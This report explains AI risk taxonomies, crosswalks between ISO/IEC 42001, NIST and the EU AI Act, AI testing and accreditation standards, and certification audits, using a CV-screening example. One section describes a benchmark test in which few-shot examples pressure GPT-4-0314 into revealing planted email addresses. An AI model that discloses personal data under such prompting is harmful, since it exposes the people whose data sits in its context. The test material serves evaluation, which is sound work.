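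For step 3, Eticas uses the grades in SKOS, a web standard for linking vocabularies. The table below defines the grades and gives examples. Four of the examples are Eticas's own mappings, and they involve two of its risks, leakage of personal data and disparate impact. Disparate impact means systematically different (usually worse) outcomes for members of protected groups. One of the four mappings links to the AI Risk Atlas, IBM's catalogue of AI risks.

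| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The two entries are interchangeable almost anywhere | Leakage of personal data, and the IBM entry on revealing personal information in output |
| Close | They are similar enough to be interchangeable for some purposes | Disparate impact, and the AIR 2024 entry on discrimination |
| Broad | The other entry is wider | Disparate impact, and "harmful bias and homogenization" in NIST AI 600-1 |
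| Narrow | The other entry is narrower | Leakage of personal data, and the EU AI Act's provision on confidentiality attacks |
| Related | The two are connected, but neither is a version of the other | Lost interviews, and the ISO control on data quality (an illustration, not an Eticas mapping) |

Under the SKOS rules, if A exactly matches B and B exactly matches C, then A exactly matches C. The same rule does not apply to close matches. Eticas treats disparate impact as a close match for both Article 10 of the EU AI Act, on data governance, and ISO control A.5.2, on the impact assessment process, but it does not follow that A.5.2 closely matches Article 10. This is easy to forget when using a taxonomy to translate between frameworks, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe theirs as a "Rosetta Stone".

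The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of security controls, uses a different grading scheme. It links its entries to ISO/IEC 42001 by set relations, such as whether one requirement contains or overlaps another, and the result can be that there is no relationship.

It is useful for a mapping to mark explicitly where the standard has no counterpart. NIST's crosswalk between a draft of ISO/IEC 42005 and its own AI risk framework does this well. Eight of the framework's 19 categories have only a dash beside them, including the choice of measurement methods and all four categories on managing risks. Readers can see immediately that an impact assessment doesn't tell a firm how to measure a risk or what to do about it.

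### The Eticas taxonomy

Three employees of Eticas, a firm that sells AI audits, wrote the paper and disclose their commercial interest. Their July 2026 draft describes version 3.0.0 of the taxonomy, which has ten categories, 21 sub-groups and 70 subcategories. Eticas arrived at 70 by splitting any risk that would take two different methods to assess and merging risks that auditors would always test together. The taxonomy reflects the firm's work on more than fifty AI systems in twelve sectors.

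Eticas's own auditors mapped the taxonomy by hand, category by category, to 18 external frameworks, and the firm calls the mappings tentative. The frameworks are grouped into three tiers. The compliance tier has seven, including the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001. The reference tier also has seven, including the NIST framework and the OECD's principles. The third tier has four research catalogues and vocabularies, including the MIT repository and AIR 2024.

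For each of the eight published categories, Galdon Clavell and colleagues report how closely its best-matching subcategory corresponds to each framework. ISO/IEC 42001 has a close or exact match in six: bias and fairness, privacy and confidentiality, reliability, governance, security and misuse, and transparency and explainability. It has no match for environmental impact or AI agents. The EU AI Act has close matches in the same six categories and a weaker one for agents.

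A category counts as a close match to ISO/IEC 42001 if even one of its subcategories matches, so close matches in six of eight categories do not amount to 75% coverage. In the privacy category, Eticas links its featured example, leakage of personal data, to seven frameworks, but ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them. Privacy still counts as a close match because of another subcategory. Outsiders cannot check the full mapping because Eticas has published only 32 of the 70 subcategories.

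Eticas has published its entry on disparate impact in full. The entry lists four mechanisms: compounded disadvantage for people who belong to several protected groups, barriers for people with disabilities, worse service for some groups, and uneven distribution of things like jobs and credit. It has ten mappings across eight frameworks, of which nine are close, one is broad and none is exact. The ISO/IEC 42001 mapping is to control A.5.2, which requires an organisation to have an impact assessment process.

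Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade this link as close and never as exact because "a harm and an activity are not the same kind of thing". A firm can do a thorough impact assessment (the activity) and still cause unequal treatment (the harm). Grading the link as exact would suggest that evidence of the assessment was also evidence about the unequal treatment.

This is a good argument, but it seems to apply more widely than Eticas intends. If a harm and an activity are different kinds of thing, it's hard to see how they could be interchangeable for any purpose, and "related" would be the natural grade. Most of the six close matches would then probably be downgraded. Governance is the likely exception, because the risk there is that nobody is accountable, and the controls in A.3 require the organisation to assign responsibilities.

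Eticas also doesn't always follow its own rule. It grades leakage of personal data as an exact match for "Prevent PII leakage", a control in AIUC-1, a certification scheme for AI agents, although preventing a leak is also an activity. It calls the EU AI Act's ban on social scoring a "distinct and narrower" link for bias, but grades the link from disparate impact to that ban as close, even though "narrow" was an available grade.

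The grades therefore depend on who assigns them, but the paper reports no test of whether two reviewers would agree. Such tests are feasible. For *Global Perspectives*, two researchers independently sorted 1,060 negative impacts from news stories into the 16 second-level categories of AIR 2024 (or "other"). Their agreement was 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. However, linking harms to controls is harder than sorting harms by type, so this score is little evidence of how well reviewers would agree on the links.

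A coverage table has no row for a risk its makers never thought of, so Eticas also ran the comparison in the other direction. Galdon Clavell and colleagues looked for each of the twelve areas of NIST AI 600-1 in their own taxonomy. They found direct coverage for seven, partial coverage for four and a gap for intellectual property. They left the gap visible and advised readers to use another framework for it. A firm could run the same check on its own risk register in an afternoon.

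### Why NIST's table looks different

NIST's crosswalk links outcomes in the institute's own framework, such as evaluating fairness and documenting the results, to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. Most links therefore connect one thing an organisation should do to another, which avoids the mismatch between harms and controls. However, the crosswalk does not grade the matches, so it does not distinguish near-duplicates from loose associations.

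The table below shows the two side by side. NIST cites the guidance in Annex B, which is numbered to match the controls in Annex A, so the last column uses the control numbers.

| Eticas category | Eticas: best match, and the part of ISO/IEC 42001 it names | NIST: controls linked to the nearest topic |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | Close; A.5 (impact assessment) | A.5.4, A.5.5 |
| Privacy and confidentiality | Close; A.7 (data) | A.2.3, A.5.2, A.7.2, A.7.3 |
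| Reliability | Close; A.5 (impact assessment) | A.6.2.4, A.6.2.5, A.6.2.7, A.8.2 |
| Governance | Close; A.2 (policies) and A.3 (internal organisation) | Spread over many rows |
| Security and misuse | Close; the standard combined with ISO/IEC 27001 | A.2.3, A.3.2, A.5.2, A.6.1.2, A.6.2.3, A.7.2, A.9.3 |
| Environmental impact | No match | A.4.5, A.5.5 |
| Transparency and explainability | Close; A.8 (information for interested parties) | For explaining the model: A.6.2.5, A.6.2.7, A.7.5, A.8.2 |
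| Agentic AI | No match | No row of its own |

The two mappings disagree quite a lot. Eticas finds nothing on the environment, while NIST finds two controls, one on societal impacts and one on computing resources. Both readings are reasonable. Neither control is about the environment, but a firm that assesses its effects on society could include its carbon emissions, and one that documents its hardware has some of the information it needs to estimate them.

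For reliability, NIST's choice of control looks better than Eticas's. NIST links valid and reliable performance to verification and validation (A.6.2.4), the control under which a firm tests its system, while Eticas links reliability to impact assessment. Eticas's summary of Annex A also omits A.6, the largest group, with nine of the 38 controls.

The Eticas and NIST mappings differ even on fairness, which both link to A.5. Eticas links disparate impact to the assessment process (A.5.2), while NIST links fairness to the assessments of individuals and of society (A.5.4 and A.5.5). NIST's fairness row does not mention testing or data. Our firm found its problem with a selection-rate test and fixed it largely by changing the training data. If the firm had used only that row, it would have written an impact assessment without running the test or changing the data.

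Because the links are not graded, links to frequently listed controls also give a firm little help in deciding what to do about a particular harm. A.5.4, on impact assessment, appears in at least sixteen rows, on subjects as varied as staff diversity, business costs and system requirements. An impact assessment can contribute to all of these, but the links don't show how much it would contribute to each.

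### Dhiman's objection to crosswalks

Dhiman, writing in August 2026, thinks better grades would not be enough, because control-by-control tables hide three differences between ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and the EU AI Act. The three differ in legal status, in what they govern and in what they mean by risk, and no choice of wording can remove those differences. If a row for our firm put the Act's rules on data, NIST's outcome on fairness and ISO's control on data quality side by side, they would look like the same obligation in different words.

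The Act is legally binding, while the other two are voluntary. Dhiman calls it a "category error" to treat an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof of obeying the law.

The Act applies to particular AI systems and to companies in particular roles, NIST's framework applies to the work of managing risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the organisation's management system. An auditor of the management system could therefore accept a company-wide procedure for checking data without establishing whether the CV program's training data meet the Act's requirements.

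The Act classifies risk largely by a list of uses, which includes employment. Organisations using NIST's framework measure risk in context, and those using ISO/IEC 42001 assess it against their own objectives and criteria. If our firm achieved a selection ratio of 0.99, an assessment based on measurement might rate the remaining risk as low, but the program would still be on the Act's list. Dhiman wants firms to record the assessment and the legal classification separately, so that a good test result never overwrites the classification.

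The objection applies to part of what Eticas does. Its tiers separate compliance documents from research catalogues, but the compliance tier puts binding law together with voluntary standards. Galdon Clavell and colleagues write that one risk, mapped once, "discharges evidence against all seven regimes at the conceptual level". The qualifier "at the conceptual level" is important because a test for leaked data may well be relevant to seven frameworks, but each has its own rules about what counts as enough evidence, and several don't require any.

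Dhiman instead proposes a register that links each control back to the provisions it serves and forward to the evidence for it. A commitment to prevent discrimination would link to a fairness policy, then to a method for measuring bias, then to the legal obligation and then to a documented evaluation. One control can serve several provisions, and one provision can need several controls. This seems sensible, but it takes more work than a three-column table. Dhiman says that nobody has yet validated the scheme in the field.

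His own summary table also shows how easily a crosswalk can overstate a match. The table lists "Annex A oversight controls" for human oversight, but none of the 38 controls has "oversight" in its name. NIST links its outcome on human oversight to controls on development processes, technical documentation and information for users. A firm could have the paperwork for all of these even if its program rejects applicants with no human involved.

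### One harm, worked through

The firm can now map its own problem, unequal outcomes in CV screening. The table splits this problem into parts, links each part to a control, and shows what the firm has on file.

| Part of the problem | Control | What the firm can show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm: fewer women reach a recruiter | Impact on individuals or groups (A.5.4) | An assessment that estimates 45,000 lost applications a year before treatment | How large a loss is acceptable |
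| Cause: past decisions by clients that hired few women | Quality of data (A.7.4) | A data requirement, and a record of removing three clients' decisions | What bias the other clients' decisions contain |
| Mechanism: lower marks for career breaks | Verification and validation (A.6.2.4) | Test reports with ratios of 0.70, 0.73 and 0.83 | Whether real applicants resemble the test set |
| Mechanism: the gap returns after an update | Operation and monitoring (A.6.2.6) | Quarterly counts from four large clients | What happens at the other clients |
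| Harm: a faulty release has already cost women interviews | Communication of incidents (A.8.4) | A plan for notifying clients | Whether the applicants ever find out |

On a strict reading, all five links are "related", because each connects part of the problem with an activity. Eticas would presumably grade the impact assessment as "close", but the grade doesn't change what the firm has to do.

The entry on incidents does not ensure that the people harmed are told. According to Aviso Consultancy's *Communication of incidents*, control A.8.4 requires a plan for communicating incidents to users of the AI system, who in this case are recruiters. If a faulty release wrongly screened out 3,000 women in March, the firm could follow its plan by emailing its clients, without contacting any of the women.

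NIST's crosswalk could wrongly reassure the firm here. One row covers ways for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal against a system's outcomes. The crosswalk links this row to the controls on user information, external reporting and incident communication, but none of them requires an appeals process. The firm should therefore add two gaps to its table, "no notice to affected applicants" and "no appeal", and decide whether to write its own controls, as the standard allows.

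Once completed, the table is useful evidence of a process. It shows that the firm has identified the harm, traced it to a cause and assigned controls to it. An auditor can follow it from "fewer women reach a recruiter" to a particular test report, and would easily notice if the report were missing.

The links don't show how well the program performs. They would be the same if the last test had produced 0.50 instead of 0.83. The firm can make the table more informative by adding the result, its date, the pass mark and the reason for that pass mark. *Toward Valid Measurement* argues that whoever designs a measurement must justify, for the particular context, the point at which a harm becomes serious enough to matter. Stating that the firm chose 0.80 before testing is not enough, because it gives no reason for choosing that number.

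The table also doesn't show that fewer women lose out on interviews or jobs. A recruiter might ignore the program's picks or widen the gap at the next stage. To find out, someone would have to count who gets interviews and jobs at the firm's clients before and after the change, and no entry in the table contains such a count.

The Eticas list of mechanisms exposes one more gap. Our firm has tested how the program distributes opportunities between women and men. It has not tested whether the program reads some groups' CVs less accurately, whether it disadvantages people with disabilities, or what happens to people who belong to more than one group. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 women in the test set are over 50, and the program picks 13% of them and 28% of the younger women:

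(2,000 × 13%) + (8,000 × 28%) = 260 + 2,240 = 2,500

The total is still 2,500 women, so the ratio to the men's 3,000 is still 0.83 and the program passes. But women over 50 get through at less than half the men's overall rate. The directors plan to extend the test to age groups, but that might miss this too if the firm tests age and sex separately and the program favours older men.

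## What do the standards require of those who test AI systems?

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a firm to have a documented testing process but lets the firm choose the tests. Meeting that requirement would not have fixed our firm's fairness test, which missed women over 50 because its designer had only thought to compare women with men. Other standards are more detailed, but they are voluntary and several are still drafts.

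The rules depend on who the tester works for. An internal team works under its employer's AI management system. An outside laboratory can seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing and calibration laboratories, which is much stricter about how a test is done.

### Testing inside the firm

In a note to clause 4.1, ISO/IEC (2023) counts "AI testers and evaluators" among the producers of AI, alongside developers, designers and operators. These are roles for organisations, so a company that only tests other people's models could set up an AI management system and get it certified. The certificate would cover how the company manages its work but would not show that the company tests well.

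At our firm the testers are two staff data scientists, and three of the controls in Annex A matter most to them. The first, A.6.2.4, covers verification and validation. Verification confirms that a system meets its specified requirements, such as a selection ratio above 0.80. Validation confirms that it meets the requirements of a particular intended use, such as whether recruiters can sensibly use the program to fill nursing posts.

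The control on operation and monitoring (A.6.2.6) extends testing beyond release, and the control on event logs (A.6.2.8) gives testers records to examine. Without logs, they could not work out why the program passed over a particular applicant in March.

The firm must make sure its testers are competent, which ISO/IEC defines as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results", but the firm decides which knowledge and skills they need. Internal auditors have to be impartial, but the standard doesn't require this of testers, so the person who trained a system could also test it. Our firm has added its own requirement that someone other than the developer sign off before each release.

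Clause 9.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires measurement methods that give valid results but does not explain how to establish that a method is valid. The standard also does not require testers to state how uncertain a result is. According to the introduction, the document "avoids specific guidance on management processes", and organisations can draw on other standards, accepted frameworks and their own experience. ISO/IEC 42001 makes only one other document binding by reference, the vocabulary ISO/IEC 22989, so an organisation can conform without using a testing standard.

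### Testing as an accredited laboratory

ISO/IEC 17025 applies to laboratories of any size, whether they test concrete, blood or software. The current edition is ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), which ISO last reviewed and confirmed in 2023. To be accredited, a laboratory must satisfy an accreditation body about both its management system and its technical competence to perform specific tests, according to IAS's *ISO/IEC Standard 17025*, a guide from one such body.

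Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory may claim conformity only for the range of activities it has documented. The *Certificate of Accreditation* that UKAS, the British accreditation body, issued to an electrical testing laboratory attests to technical competence "for a defined scope", which a separate schedule sets out. A schedule from JSM (2026), Malaysia's national standards department, runs to 20 pages for one software-testing laboratory and lists the products, the properties tested and the method for each. It covers properties such as reliability, security and usability, but for software in general and not for AI. Anyone who buys an "accredited" AI test should therefore check that the laboratory's schedule lists that test.

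The two arrangements compare roughly as follows:

| | Internal team under ISO/IEC 42001 | Laboratory accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The organisation decides what its testers need to know and keeps evidence of it | An accreditation body assesses the laboratory's competence for the tests in its scope |
| Independence | No rule for testers | The laboratory must identify threats to its impartiality and show how it removes or reduces them |
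| Method validation | The organisation chooses methods that should give valid results | The laboratory must show that its methods suit their intended use, including methods it has developed itself |
| Uncertainty | No specific requirement | The laboratory must evaluate it and have a rule for handling it when it reports a pass or fail |
| Records | Test results and event logs | Technical records detailed enough for someone to repeat the test |

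A laboratory must be impartial, but it does not have to be a separate organisation. It can be a "defined part of a legal entity", so an AI developer could run an accredited laboratory in-house. ISO/IEC took its definition of impartiality from the standard for certification bodies and deleted the word "independence" from a note to the definition. The laboratory must not let commercial or financial pressure compromise its work, and possible threats include ownership, contracts and shared resources. A laboratory that earned 70% of its income from one AI developer would presumably have to list this as a risk and show how it addresses that risk.

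An accredited laboratory must keep what it learns from a test confidential unless the customer agrees to disclosure or the law requires it. A developer could therefore pay for an accredited test, get a poor result and never disclose it.

To explain validation, ISO/IEC 17025 gives the example of a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which a laboratory may also validate for human blood serum. Even if the chemistry is much the same, someone has to check that the procedure works on serum. Similarly, a fairness test that works on English CVs might not work on German ones, which often include a photograph and a date of birth.

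The rule on uncertainty could change the result of our firm's own test. Suppose an accredited laboratory repeats the test on the retrained program and gets the same figures, with 2,500 of 10,000 women and 3,000 of 10,000 men selected. Another sample of applications would have given a slightly different ratio. If the CVs are a random sample, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is

√(0.75 ÷ 2,500 + 0.70 ÷ 3,000) ≈ 0.023

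and the 95% interval around the ratio of 0.83 runs from 0.796 to 0.872. The pass mark of 0.80 is just inside it.

The laboratory therefore needs a decision rule, the ISO/IEC 17025 term for a rule that describes how it accounts for uncertainty when it states that something meets a requirement. If the rule simply compares the measured ratio with the pass mark, the program passes. If the whole interval has to lie above 0.80, the program narrowly fails. It passes again with a one-sided 95% limit, which is 0.802, so the rule has to specify which limit to use. Our firm reported 0.83 and a pass, and ISO/IEC 42001 did not require it to report anything more.

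Accreditation is most useful where laboratories already agree on methods, and for AI they often do not. A network of ten government members, including the AI institutes of Britain, Japan and the United States, completed its first guidance on best practice in evaluation only at a meeting in July 2026. Members there were still raising open questions about how to evaluate AI agents, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). BMTA, a British trade association for measurement and testing, reported in February 2026 that the National Physical Laboratory would lead a new Centre for AI Measurement.

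Commercial assurance schemes are appearing in the meantime. Singal (2026) reported in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* that the British standards body now offers schemes for high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models and product risk management.

### Which AI testing standards exist?

A firm that wants more detail than ISO/IEC 42001 provides will probably look first at the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI. Of the four parts below, only Part 2 has a confirmed publication date. The table also includes related documents on AI quality and robustness.

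| Document | Subject | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published November 2025 | Requirements and guidance |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation analysis | Second final draft, registered for approval in February 2026 | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | Draft project, registered in April 2025 | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Quality of generative AI that turns text prompts into text | Draft project | Requirements and guidance |
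| ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality model for AI systems | Published 2023; a second edition is in draft | Definitions of qualities |
| ISO/IEC TS 25058 | Evaluating AI systems with a quality model | Published January 2024, due for revision | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks | Draft, February 2026 | Methodology |

"TS" stands for technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard. The introduction to Part 2 describes Parts 3, 7 and 8 in the present tense, so a reader could easily assume that all three were already available.

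Part 2 contains few requirements of its own. ISO/IEC (2025) requires testers to determine a suitable way of treating each risk that testing can address. They must also follow the test processes in an older software-testing standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-2, and document their work as ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3 specifies. A firm that wanted to follow Part 2 would therefore need to buy at least two more standards.

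Under Part 2, risks determine the tests. Testers identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how serious each problem is, rank the problems and choose tests for them. They use Guide 51's meaning of risk rather than the broader one in ISO/IEC 42001, although the same subcommittee worked on both Part 2 and ISO/IEC 42001. A firm using both should probably keep a separate column for each meaning in its risk register.

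Part 2 also adds two levels to the usual sequence of software tests, which runs from single units of code to the complete system. Data quality testing examines the data behind a model, and model testing checks whether the model performs acceptably in its intended context. Our firm could have used both. A data representativeness test would have compared its 20,000 old applications with the ones its clients receive now. The specification defines test data as separate from training data. If the firm had trained the program on some of those 20,000 applications, the test results could have made the program look better than it was.

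Even so, Part 2 doesn't require a firm to test for every risk. It notes that the most effective way to treat a risk sometimes involves no testing, and gives accepting the risk as an example.

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. According to ISO/IEC, Part 7 will give guidance on planning and carrying out such exercises on any type of AI system, including how to identify lines of attack and report the findings. Part 8 will build on Part 7, which is also unfinished. Part 8's scope in ISO/IEC's catalogue covers quality assessment, including safety, and methods for interpreting the results. It is the only one of the three drafts meant to contain requirements.

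SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* reports that Singapore proposed Part 8. The article describes red teaming as ethical hackers simulating cyberattacks, which is too narrow for this report because someone can make a chatbot fail, for example by getting it to insult a customer, without attacking a computer.

ISO/IEC 25059 lists qualities to test for. It extends an existing quality model for software. The summary *ISO/IEC 25059* by arc42, a software-architecture project, counts six additions to that model. The contents list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 25059* (2024) shows that these additions include user controllability and functional adaptability.

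ISO and IEC changed the definition of functional correctness, meaning whether a program gives the right results, because AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". A program that misjudges one CV in a hundred might be excellent, although a calculator with the same error rate would be broken. Testers of AI systems therefore usually have to decide how many errors are too many, and the quality model does not set a limit.

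### From a named risk to a grade

Eticas has published one complete example of how a tester gets from a named risk to a verdict. The example concerns leakage of personal data by GPT-4-0314, an OpenAI model from March 2023, and uses figures from DecodingTrust, a published benchmark. The figures illustrate the method but don't show how current models behave.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues proceed as follows:

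1. **Choose a mechanism.** Personal data can leak in several ways. This test concerns disclosure, in which someone enters personal data into a model's context (the text it is working with) and the model later reveals it to another person.
2. **Choose a metric.** The disclosure rate is the share of trials in which the planted data, here an email address, appears in the model's output.
3. **Vary the pressure.** In the mildest version, the tester simply asks. In the next, the prompt includes one example of the model giving personal data away, and in the harshest it includes three.
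4. **Measure.** The disclosure rates are 0%, 51% and 84%.
5. **Convert each rate into a severity.** Eticas uses a scale from 0 to 5, divided into bands. The three results score 1, 4 and 5.
6. **Grade the risk.** The grade, from A to E, depends on the worst severity. This is 5, so the model gets an E. Because two of the three results have a severity of 3 or more, Eticas also marks the problem as "systemic".

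The average disclosure rate of 45% would have hidden the most useful finding, which is that the model refused a plain request every time but complied about half the time after a single example. A company that wanted to use the model would need to know whether its users could supply such examples.

Using the worst result makes the grade depend heavily on the choice of tests. A tester who stopped after the plain requests would have recorded a rate of 0% and a severity of 1. Adding a harsher test can never improve the grade, so a thorough laboratory will tend to give worse grades than a less thorough one. Two grades are therefore comparable only if both testers used equally harsh tests.

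The severity bands matter just as much. For disclosure, the highest severity starts at a rate of 60%. For memorisation, where a model reproduces personal data from its training, it starts at 30%, because the people affected don't know that the model holds their data. On that stricter scale, the 51% result would also have scored 5. If Eticas had started the top disclosure band at 90%, the same model behaviour would have given a worst score of 4 and presumably a grade of D.

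Both thresholds are judgements, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues call the bands a "first-pass calibration". They also warn that in regulated settings a single leak may justify a higher severity whatever the rate. Eticas has published the thresholds for this example but keeps those for its other tests private. Another laboratory could therefore get the same percentages for the same model but would not always be able to reproduce the grade.

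The E reflects how the system performs under particular conditions. To know how many people have had their email addresses exposed, one would also need to know how often anyone puts the model under that kind of pressure and whose data are in its context when they do.

### What does a clean result show?

A rate of 0% also needs careful interpretation. Suppose our firm adds a chat assistant that answers recruiters' questions about applicants. The testers worry that the assistant might show one client's recruiter the details of another client's applicant. Eticas also lists this mechanism, which it calls "cross-customer contamination", but has no test for it yet, so the firm writes its own. It runs 300 independent trials and finds no leaks.

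If the true leak rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no leaks in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a true rate of 1%, that gives

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

An assistant that leaks once in every hundred questions would still get a clean result in 300 trials about 5% of the time. A clean result therefore rules out a leak rate above roughly 1% at 95% confidence, but not a rate of 1% or lower. The "rule of three" approximates this upper limit as 3 divided by the number of trials.

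| Trials with no failure | Highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | About 1 in a million |

Whether 1% is reassuring depends on how much people use the assistant. If recruiters ask it 200,000 questions a year, a 1% leak rate would mean 2,000 leaks. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show whether it is.

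The trials also have to be independent. If the firm ran each of 30 questions ten times and the assistant answered each question the same way every time, the firm would have only 30 independent trials. The upper limit would then be about 10%, even though the test report listed 300 runs.

The calculation applies only to the conditions the firm tested, so more trials cannot make up for testing the wrong ones. GPT-4-0314 disclosed nothing in response to plain requests, and more of those requests would not have revealed the 51% disclosure rate that appeared after one example.

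### Which tests, how many, and what result?

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves each of these choices to the organisation. Our firm could test its chat assistant with 30 plain requests, having set the criterion that the leak rate should be below 10%. Thirty clean answers would meet that criterion, since the exact upper limit for 30 trials is 9.5%. The firm would have documented its method, set its criteria and kept its results. An auditor could ask why it ran only 30 trials or tried no harder requests, and might find its reasons weak, but could not point to a clause that required 300 trials or harder requests.

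This is partly reasonable, because no single number of trials could suit both a spam filter and a program that calculates insulin doses, and specific tests go out of date quickly. A list of mandatory benchmarks written in 2023 would now be full of tests designed for models like GPT-4-0314.

But some requirements would not have gone out of date. ISO and IEC could have required organisations to report the number of trials, the conditions and the uncertainty of each result without prescribing any particular test. ISO/IEC 17025 already requires laboratories to evaluate uncertainty, whether they test concrete or blood.

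A firm can close much of the gap itself by adopting ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 in its test procedure, setting a minimum number of trials and writing down a decision rule. These become the firm's own requirements, and its internal audit has to check whether its testers follow them. If the procedure requires 3,000 trials and the testers run 300, the firm has a nonconformity to correct.

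## How is conformity audited, and what does a certificate prove?

So far, only a colleague from finance has checked our firm's records. To get a certificate, the firm has to pay outsiders to check them. ISO doesn't do these checks or issue certificates, and it doesn't let anyone use its logo in connection with certification, so a company that describes itself as "certified by ISO" is mistaken.

Private certification bodies audit organisations, and accreditation bodies check the certification bodies. According to ISMS-AC (2026), a Japanese accreditor, each level has its own standard. The organisation must meet ISO/IEC 42001. The certification body must meet ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The accreditation body must meet ISO/IEC 17011. ISO/IEC 42006 was published in July 2025, nineteen months after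 ISO/IEC 42001.

### From application to renewal

India's accreditor, NABCB, reprints many of the rules for certification bodies in a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). Our firm first chooses a certification body and applies to it. The application must cover the scope the firm wants, its sites, any outsourced processes, and which consultant, if any, helped build the management system. The certification body then decides whether it is competent to do the work. If it declines, it must explain why.

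The firm proposes the scope, but the certification body must make sure it includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. Our firm could not include its documentation team and leave out the developers. It must also address its links to anything outside the scope, such as the rented language model. It can still leave out the interview-scheduling tool, which is a separate product.

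The first audit has two stages. Stage 1 is mainly a document review. The auditor reads the scope statement, the risk and impact assessments and the statement of applicability, then judges whether the firm is ready for stage 2. The auditor might notice, for example, that the firm has excluded the controls on use even though two people in its own personnel department have user accounts. The firm would then have a few weeks to correct its statement of applicability.

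In stage 2 the auditors check whether people do what the documents describe. They interview staff, watch them work and read records, usually on the firm's premises. They can do some of this remotely if the certification body has first analysed the risks of doing so and recorded its reasons.

They can read only a sample of the records. Suppose the firm made 40 releases last year, and four of them went out without a fairness test, which the colleague from finance overlooked. The auditors pick eight releases at random. They miss the problem if all four untested releases are among the 32 they leave out, and the chance of that is

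(32 × 31 × 30 × 29) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.39

So auditors would miss the problem about two times in five, or four times in five if only one release had skipped the test. A good auditor improves on these odds by looking where trouble is likely, for example at small updates released in a hurry.

The next step depends on how serious the findings are. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. One untested release in a sample of eight would probably be minor, while four would almost certainly be major. Several minor nonconformities against the same requirement can also add up to a major one.

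Before granting a certificate, the certification body must verify that the firm has corrected any major nonconformity and dealt with its cause. If it cannot verify this within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, it only has to accept the firm's plan, so a newly certified firm may still have the minor problems that its auditors found.

Someone who took no part in the audit makes the certification decision, and the three-year cycle starts on that date. The certification body must carry out a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year except the year of recertification, and the first must take place within twelve months of the decision. In these shorter audits, the auditors look at earlier findings, complaints, internal audits and changes, and sample the rest. A recertification audit must take place in the third year, before the certificate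 expires. The certification body can also suspend or withdraw a certificate, or reduce its scope.

Between audits, the firm must report without delay anything that may affect its management system's ability to conform. NABCB's checklist gives examples, including new owners, new key managers and major changes to processes, but it does not list an updated AI model. If the supplier changes the language model in February and the next audit is in November, no outsider has to examine the effect for nine months.

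### What does ISO/IEC 42006 add?

Much of ISO/IEC 42006 concerns the auditors. Each needs education equivalent to university level, at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and at least one year's experience with AI systems. Each also needs 24 hours of audit training and must have completed at least ten audit days or three management-system audits in the past five years.

A year is not very long, but the audit team must collectively know all 38 controls, understand bias and data quality, and know the client's technology and business. The team must also be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously harmed people back to the responsible part of the management system. This last requirement seems particularly useful because it links an audit of paperwork to the people affected.

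Italy's accreditation body, Accredia, asks certification bodies to show through tests or simulated audits that auditor training worked, not just list the courses taken. Its *Circolare tecnica DC N° 08/2026* (2026) also asks them to show that an auditor's experience involves current technology and methods.

Experienced auditors of AI management systems are scarce because the standard is new. An audit team leader normally needs experience from at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Until the end of 2027, three information-security audits are enough instead, so some people who lead AI audits today may have gained their experience in information security.

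ISO/IEC 42006 also has a binding annex on audit time, to stop certification bodies from selling audits too short to find problems. According to the headings in the final draft (ISO, 2025), certification bodies start from the number of people involved in the AI life cycle, then adjust the result. The adjustments matter because a team of ten can run a program that screens millions of applicants. Accredia lets certification bodies choose between two calculation methods, so two of them might quote the same firm different numbers of audit days.

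Before the audit, the client has to tell the certification body whether it will withhold any confidential material, such as source code or raw data. The certification body then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that material. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the client arranges access. If it can, the client may get a certificate even though no auditor has looked at the training data.

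Finally, ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to determine whether the organisation has achieved the objectives it set for its AI management system. Our firm's auditors would have to ask whether the firm met its target ratio of 0.80, as well as how it tests the ratio. This goes somewhat further than checking that a process exists, although the firm still chose the target.

### How to read a certificate

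A certificate is short, and most of its lines limit what it covers. EY Advisory, an Italian consultancy that also builds AI systems, has published a typical one, ACM Cert's *Certificato N. IT26-08316* (2026), which is the source for the middle column below.

| Line | EY Advisory's certificate | What a reader should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | EY Advisory S.p.A., Milan, with its sites in an annex | Is this the company that will do the work? |
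| Scope | Ten activities, from design to monitoring and improvement, for AI systems and AI-enabled services | Does it include the product or service in question? |
| Standard | ISO/IEC 42001:2023, and the Italian edition of 2024 | Is this the current edition? |
| Statement of applicability | Version of 31 January 2026 | Has the company dropped or changed any controls since? |
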